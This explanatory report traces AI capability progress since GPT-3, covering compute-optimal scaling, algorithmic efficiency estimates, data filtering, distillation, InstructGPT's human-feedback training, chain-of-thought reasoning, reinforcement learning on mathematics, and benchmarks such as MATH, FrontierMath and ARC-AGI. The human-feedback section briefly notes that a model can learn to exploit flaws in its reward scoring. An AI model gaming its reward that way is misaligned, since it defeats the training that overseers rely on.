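Chinchilla scored 4.8 points higher than Gopher on Winogrande. A straight line that DeepMind fitted to its own models in 2021 implied that this gain would require a model seven times larger than Gopher. On MMLU, 73 forecasters with good records had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that 15 months early.

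Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher was uneven. Gopher still did better on four MMLU subjects and four BIG-Bench tasks, and five of those eight involve mathematics or logic. Chinchilla also used a better procedure for adjusting its parameters and a slightly different mix of text, so the balance between model size and amount of training text may not explain the whole gain. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare.

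Developers have since trained models on even more text per parameter than GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. That calculation leaves out the compute needed each time someone uses the model, which rises with the model's size. Many developers therefore train small models on much more text than the rule suggests. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 39 tokens per parameter and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900.

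### Measuring better methods

Better balance is one of many changes that let a model reach the same result with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the overall gain for image classifiers by counting the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program that set off the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

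Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold, so each operation in 2018 did the work of 25 operations in 2012. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these two figures to get the growth in effective compute, which was 7.5 million-fold. A developer who only scaled up the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of that year's largest training runs to match the largest models of 2018.

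Cotra based her forecast on a 16-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, which was probably too long. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) put the doubling time at about nine months and explained that measuring against a low target, such as AlexNet's accuracy, misses much of the progress. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about a 2.7-fold gain per year.

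Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. Single benchmarks wear out quickly, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. On it, each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score follows an S-curve in the difference between the two. Winogrande sits at 0, GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

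capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and the training text. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

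This estimate depends heavily on k. The values from the three Llama generations were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and using 0.12 more than triples the estimated yearly gain. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year.

The compute needed to match an existing capability may fall faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and found that the compute needed, including post-training, fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, the largest Llama 3.1 and Grok-3. Each had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so the next model to match it looked like a huge advance.

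| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | leading language models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
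| MIRI | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | disputed |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and attributed this wide range to a lack of good data.

How accurate the 2020 forecasts look depends on how fast methods are assumed to have improved. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and used about 64 times the compute. If better methods multiplied effective compute by 2.7 a year, they added a factor of about 16, so GPT-4 had roughly 1,000 times GPT-3's effective compute. At six times a year, the figure is roughly 10,000. Effective compute is the fairer comparison because the forecasters mostly asked what scaling alone would do. By that measure, Barba's multiple of about 100, which looked close for HellaSwag, looks too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

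But the benchmarks show little sign of such a gain. GPT-4 landed on Finnveden's curve, which made no allowance for better methods. The sixfold yearly rate also breaks down for weaker models. Five years at that rate would let a developer match GPT-3 with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI used to train the smallest of its eight models in 2020, which could barely beat guessing on Winogrande. A rate measured on the strongest models of one period evidently does not apply to every earlier level of skill.

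The effect of better methods is easier to see on newer tests. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With k at 0.168, that gain would take about 500 times as much compute if nothing else changed. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which probably used about ten times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold increase accounts for 0.39 points of the gain. The rest came from better methods, including the reasoning training that OpenAI added after GPT-4.

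### Better text and distillation

The loss formula includes the number of training tokens but not their content. Much of the web is advertising, spam and repeated text, and a model that trains on it uses compute to learn to predict it. OpenAI already filtered the web pages for GPT-3. Later filters are more selective, and some use a small classifier to pick out pages that resemble good explanations and answers.

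DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by university and company researchers, tested many filters on the same web archive while keeping the model and training method fixed. With the best filter, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 25 times as many parameters and about three times the training compute, scored 43.9%. Some of that advantage came from a better balance between model size and amount of training text. The filter's effect is clearer in a comparison with another 7-billion-parameter model trained on public data. DataComp-LM's model scored 6.6 points higher with 40% less compute.

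Distillation uses a large model to teach a small one. In the original form, the small model learns to reproduce the large model's probabilities for the next token. After "She put the cheese back in the", ordinary training text contains only the word that came next, such as "fridge". The large model's probabilities also show that "refrigerator" would fit nearly as well and that "volcano" would not, so the small model can learn more from each token. In a simpler form, the large model writes answers to many questions, and the small model trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

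In January 2025, DeepSeek used the simpler form to train six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from its large reasoning model, R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. It scored 83.9% on 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, however, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. A small model can copy a way of working through problems, but it has much less room for facts. DeepSeek also tried giving a 32-billion-parameter model the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1, without the worked answers. That model scored 47.0% on a hard mathematics competition, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%.

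Small models from 2025 also beat GPT-3 on some, but not all, of the old benchmarks. The scores for OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 come from tests by Chizhov and colleagues, and all the scores are from prompts without solved examples.

| Model | Parameters | Test | Score | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | HellaSwag | 87% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | PIQA | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Winogrande | 58.9% | 70.2% |

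GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sells as a small, cheap model, scores 1.66 on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly above the original GPT-4's 1.60. OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

A distilled model looks more efficient than it is, because its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large model it learned from. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their estimate of yearly progress. Distillation shows that a small model can have a skill, but not that anyone could have produced that skill without first training a large model.

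### Human feedback

GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so a user who typed an instruction might get back more instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to do what users asked, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they had screened for their judgement of sensitive and harmful text, and took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI. The training had three steps:

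1. **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these as ordinary text. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **A reward model.** The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate model with 6 billion parameters learned to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 further prompts. The training software adjusted it to make answers with high scores more likely.

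The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer a person will prefer. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A 1-point lead in score means a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer that answer, and a 3-point lead means a 95% chance. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limited how well any such model could predict their choices. In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from the one produced in the first step, because a model can otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

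The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not gone into the training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time when comparing it with GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The third step of InstructGPT's training took about 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had used.

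Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the preference for InstructGPT depended on the judges or the prompts. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The other test prompts might have favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier versions of it.

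The contractors compared the models only with each other, so the result does not measure human-level work. The small model also had less knowledge than the large one. Training on feedback at first lowered scores on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and DROP, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in more ordinary pretraining. The main improvement was in the model's ability to identify what the user wanted, which Nostalgebraist had separated from the ability to do the task. GPT-3's better results with a good prompt fit this explanation, because the prompt supplied some of the same help.

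The study is also evidence against using benchmarks to judge how useful a model is. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other copies of GPT-3 on large collections of benchmark tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to one 78% of the time and to the other 79%. Classification and question answering, the usual content of benchmarks, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while more than half were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

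### Whether better methods depend on compute

Supporters of scale argue that better methods are themselves a product of compute, so the gains from methods are indirectly gains from scale. Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the field's progress was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware".

One argument is that many improvements matter only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measured the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which GPT-3 uses. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the gain as about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. Extending the trend to 1.3 ×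 10²² FLOP gives 352 times. This change made up 72% of the gains in the study, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data made up most of the rest.

The remaining 28% is a factor of about 10. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so on this account pretraining methods gave its successors about a tenfold gain by 2023, much less than a sixfold gain each year would imply. However, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and the study counts only the improvements it tested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the 2020 balance until 2022 because the mistake probably made little difference until training runs became very large.

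Researchers may also need a lot of compute to find improvements. To test this, Peter Barnett (2025), who is not the Matthew Barnett of the Direct Approach, estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* how much compute went into developing each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would still have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if hardware had been capped at eight Nvidia H100 chips. Good ideas can therefore come from small experiments, though a company may still need large ones to learn which ideas keep working at full size.

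Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a stronger link, in which spending on compute contributes to progress in methods. Compute and the length of the tasks that AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so their model predicts that a slowdown in compute would slow the growth in task length in proportion. That prediction depends on the assumed link, which the two trends can't establish because rising together doesn't show that one causes the other.

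Evidence from 2026 weakens the link between progress and the size of the final training run. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found its models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was helping with the research. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better methods, though he calls compute an important foundation for research. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes post-training, so large, uncounted reinforcement learning runs cannot explain those models' gains. None of this rules out compute spent on experiments as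 a cause, and experiments now take up most of the leading companies' research budgets.

### Pretraining from 2024 to 2026

If better methods had run out, the loss after pretraining should have stopped falling. It nearly did from 2022 to early 2026, when it fell by about 0.022 a year, but from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses for 13 models. By the 2020 scaling formula, a developer would get the slower rate by less than doubling its compute each year, and the faster rate by increasing it about 50-fold each year. Both compute estimates are rough, because these losses are for code.

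Scaling still lowered the loss during the slow years. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released at the time, reached a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. OpenAI nevertheless built its next products on smaller models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining continues to improve. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

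Models still became more capable during the slow years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change at the same date with their own scale. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and both results come from Epoch's benchmark data, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

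Kaplan's December 2026 figures separate the two effects better because they give both each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's version of that index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Most of the progress in those years came after pretraining. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5, which was better pretrained, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. IT之家 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

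## Reasoning and mathematics

Much of the progress after pretraining came from training models to reason. That progress is easiest to measure in mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Mathematics was also a clear weakness of GPT-3, which could add small numbers reliably but do little more.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind and solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was almost perfect on two-digit sums, but its scores fell quickly on harder problems. The model with 13 billion parameters scored below 10% on all ten kinds.

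| Problem | GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| four-digit addition and subtraction | 25% to 26% |
| three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |
| five-digit addition and subtraction | 9% to 10% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorized the three-digit sums it was tested on. Researchers searched its training data for the 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But unlike GPT-3, a person who knows how to carry can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as three-digit ones.

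GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic came partly from the way numbers were split into tokens. Its vocabulary has single tokens for strings of digits that are common on the web, and the software splits other numbers into pieces. A four-digit number might become one token, two pairs of digits, or a group of three and a single digit. To add two such numbers in columns, the model has to identify the digits in each token and the place value of each digit.

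In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues showed that how numbers are written strongly affects whether a model learns arithmetic. Their model failed to learn five-digit addition from ordinary tokens, but it learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits when they put a marker for its place value next to each digit. Models of every size they tried still failed on numbers longer than those in training.

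Later models still had a milder form of the problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. In *Tokenization Counts* (2024), Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that these models added more accurately when commas forced the groups to start from the right, as in 1,234. The gap was smaller in larger models, so size can partly make up for poor grouping.

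### The MATH benchmark

Competition problems, unlike arithmetic, require the solver to find a procedure rather than follow a fixed one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Each has one correct final answer, such as 2/3, and a program checks the solver's answer against it.

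University students attempted 20 of the problems to provide a rough human score. They had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing points only through arithmetic errors. Each answer was worth 5 percentage points, so these scores are approximate.

Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. GPT-3 got 5.2%, and the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, got 5.4%. The comparison favored GPT-2, because Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it on millions of mathematics exercises, while GPT-3 was only given a few examples in its prompt. That training let the smallest GPT-2 match a version of GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters that had been fine-tuned on MATH but not trained on the exercises.

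Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, nearly 10²⁴ times as many as GPT-3, to score 40% on the MATH benchmark, the same as a student who disliked mathematics. They called this size impractical and concluded that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

A straight line through the four GPT-2 models gives about the same figure. Their scores rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as their size grew about 15-fold, or roughly 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. Going from 6.9% to 40% at that rate would take 26 more tenfold increases. The estimate therefore depends on a rise of 1.5 points. A rate of 2 points per tenfold increase would give about 10²⁶ parameters, and a rate of 1 point would give about 10⁴². Scores this close to zero are also a poor basis for a forecast, as Owen later found on other tests.

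The MATH paper also reported that models scored lower when they wrote out a solution before giving the answer than when they answered immediately, which looks odd today.

### Forecasts of MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH benchmark, set up a contest to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on it. The contest ran on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark covered. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 30, 2022. On that day Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%.

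| Forecast | Expected score on MATH | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021, for June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021, for June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% before January 2025 |
| Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for 2026 | about a 25% chance of more than 50.3% | above 50.3% by 2023 |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, for 2024 | a 5% chance of more than 55% | 69.6% by June 2023 |

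The best score before Minerva was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, rather than far too low, if Google had published a day later. The longer-range forecasts did not depend on such timing, and they were also too low.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, did not accuse the forecasters of carelessness. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, which was too cautious as well. In 2021 he had himself been surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

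The forecasts improved once forecasters had seen Minerva. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the June 2023 result fell near the middle of the range he had published in July 2022. AI experts in the 2022 tournament did better than its superforecasters. The last MATH figure in the table comes from a Metaculus question, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which closed at the start of 2025.

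### Writing out the steps

A language model does the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, all of its work must fit into the computation for the first token of the answer, however hard the problem is. If it writes intermediate results first, it does more computation with each new token and can use the results it has already written. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

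Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells two-thirds of them and bakes 10 more. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to produce 26 immediately, but one that does can first note that the baker sold 32, then that 16 were left, and then add 10.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google compared prompts that differed only in their examples. One version showed questions with their answers, and the other also showed the steps in between. The table gives the scores of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

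| PaLM's size | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Written steps slightly lowered the smallest model's score, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues had found with small models a year earlier. They more than tripled the score of the 540-billion-parameter model, with no further training. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added 8 points without the steps and 27 points with them. A forecast based on scores without the steps would have missed most of what the larger model could do.

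Minerva built on this. Google took PaLM and trained it further on 26 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and its final answer was the one that came up most often. According to Google's paper on Minerva, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the scores on MATH were:

| Size | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, most common answer |
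|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which has 67 times as many parameters, even when Minerva generated only one solution per problem. A straight line through Minerva's single-solution scores reaches 40% at about 1.6 trillion parameters, almost 23 orders of magnitude fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated. When the most common answer among several solutions was used, the 62-billion-parameter model, about a third of GPT-3's size, had already passed 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing size alone would not work, since PaLM had three times GPT-3's parameters and got only 8.8%. The new methods they called for came within 16 months.

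GPT-4 scored about 42% on MATH in 2023 without special preparation for the test, though its training had included some of the benchmark's practice problems. That year OpenAI raised the score to 69.6% by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and on the model's own worked solutions that reached the correct answer. OpenAI meant the training on solutions only to teach a tidy format, but Steinhardt thought it probably also raised accuracy, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

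GPT-4 scored higher still, at 84.3%, when it could run code. That result did not count for the forecasting questions because the competitions ban calculators. A program can solve many of the hardest problems by trying 1,000 possible answers, which tests programming more than mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers

Keeping a model's correct solutions and training on them is close to the method that OpenAI introduced on a large scale with o1 in September 2024. Training of this kind repeats three steps:

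1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known one or, for a programming problem, runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning scored answers with a model that predicted what people would like. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems instead scores answers by whether they are correct, so it does not need human judges and can run on millions of attempts.

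Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so training usually has a success to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. Pretraining still matters partly because a better pretrained model starts out able to solve more problems at least some of the time.

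Models trained this way write much longer solutions, check their work and go back when something looks wrong. This helps in long calculations, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time.

OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad team, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%. In figures Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain the difference.

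DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company published their size and how it trained them. Its reasoning model R1 started from the same 671-billion-parameter base as DeepSeek-V3. On the AIME problems, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek estimated that the additional training cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. Both figures leave out earlier experiments. DeepSeek also trained a version without human-written demonstrations, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during reinforcement learning.

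The next table collects the comparisons in which the base model stayed the same or nearly the same.

| Base model | What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | steps before the answer | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | most common of many answers | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% |
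| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |

Making PaLM almost nine times as large raised its answer-only score on GSM8K by 8 points. The changes in the table raised scores by 17 to 62 points without making the model larger, but they required more computation for every answer, which moved some of the computation from training to use.

### Reasoning without written steps

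Newer models depend less on written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's models had to give the answer as the first token of the reply, with no hidden reasoning.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| grade-school word problems | 84% | 97% |
| competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |

GPT-5.5, answering without writing out its steps, scored higher on grade-school problems than PaLM had when it wrote them out. On the competition problems, GPT-6 Astra gained another 12 points when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the question. The numbers were irrelevant to the question, so the gain probably came from the extra computation the model does while processing them.

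OpenAI has not said how large either model is, and it trained both with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The test cannot show which of these improved the immediate answers, but it does show that models have become better at mathematics since GPT-3 even without a chain of thought.

### FrontierMath and the Olympiad

By 2025, the best models scored above 95% on MATH, so researchers needed harder problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026.

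| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | revised |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

The scores for the revised version come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch replaced the original 48 problems in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main score counts only the private ones. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 of 41 problems solved. The jump from 38% to 83% partly reflects the change of problems, but the last three rows are comparable with each other.

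OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an advantage, but the scores on the other 20 problems do not support it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of which were hidden from OpenAI. It solved only six in each run, so one run can understate what a model can do.

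The models could search the web and run code, which olympiad competitors cannot do. Epoch allows this because the problems are secret and mathematicians look up papers too.

Models have also caught up with the best competitors. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A model doesn't have to be large to do well. FM-Pochi-32B, an open model from the Austrian nonprofit Fields Model Initiative, reached bronze-medal level on Olympiad problems, according to the group's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Its name indicates 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3.

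### ARC-AGI and its test conditions

Good results in mathematics might come from training on an enormous number of similar problems. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system deals with something new. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

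At the end of 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026. The foundation also holds a competition in which entries must run without internet access, and the winner in December 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Fields Model Initiative won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning programs are open source, so high scores no longer require a leading company's largest model.

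ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player must explore to find out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tested the games, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the typical person who completed the level. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%.

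A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, called the provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses older material when the record gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
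| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the newer model's score came from the setup with kept reasoning. Within either column, the improvement is still very large, at between 55 and 62 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for presenting the higher score as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

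Which setup is fairer depends on the question. The standard one treats all companies' models alike, but the provider adapter comes closer to the conditions in which people play, since a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and any customer could use them. He ruled out only software built around the benchmark.

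ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also lists the model's scores at each reasoning setting a user can choose. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the maximum. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. It still declined to call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

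### What remains uneven

Models that get almost everything right on FrontierMath still fail on most problems that mathematicians have not solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computation for each question. A solution had to be a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Because no person had solved any of them, the result shows a limit of the models but not that they are behind people.

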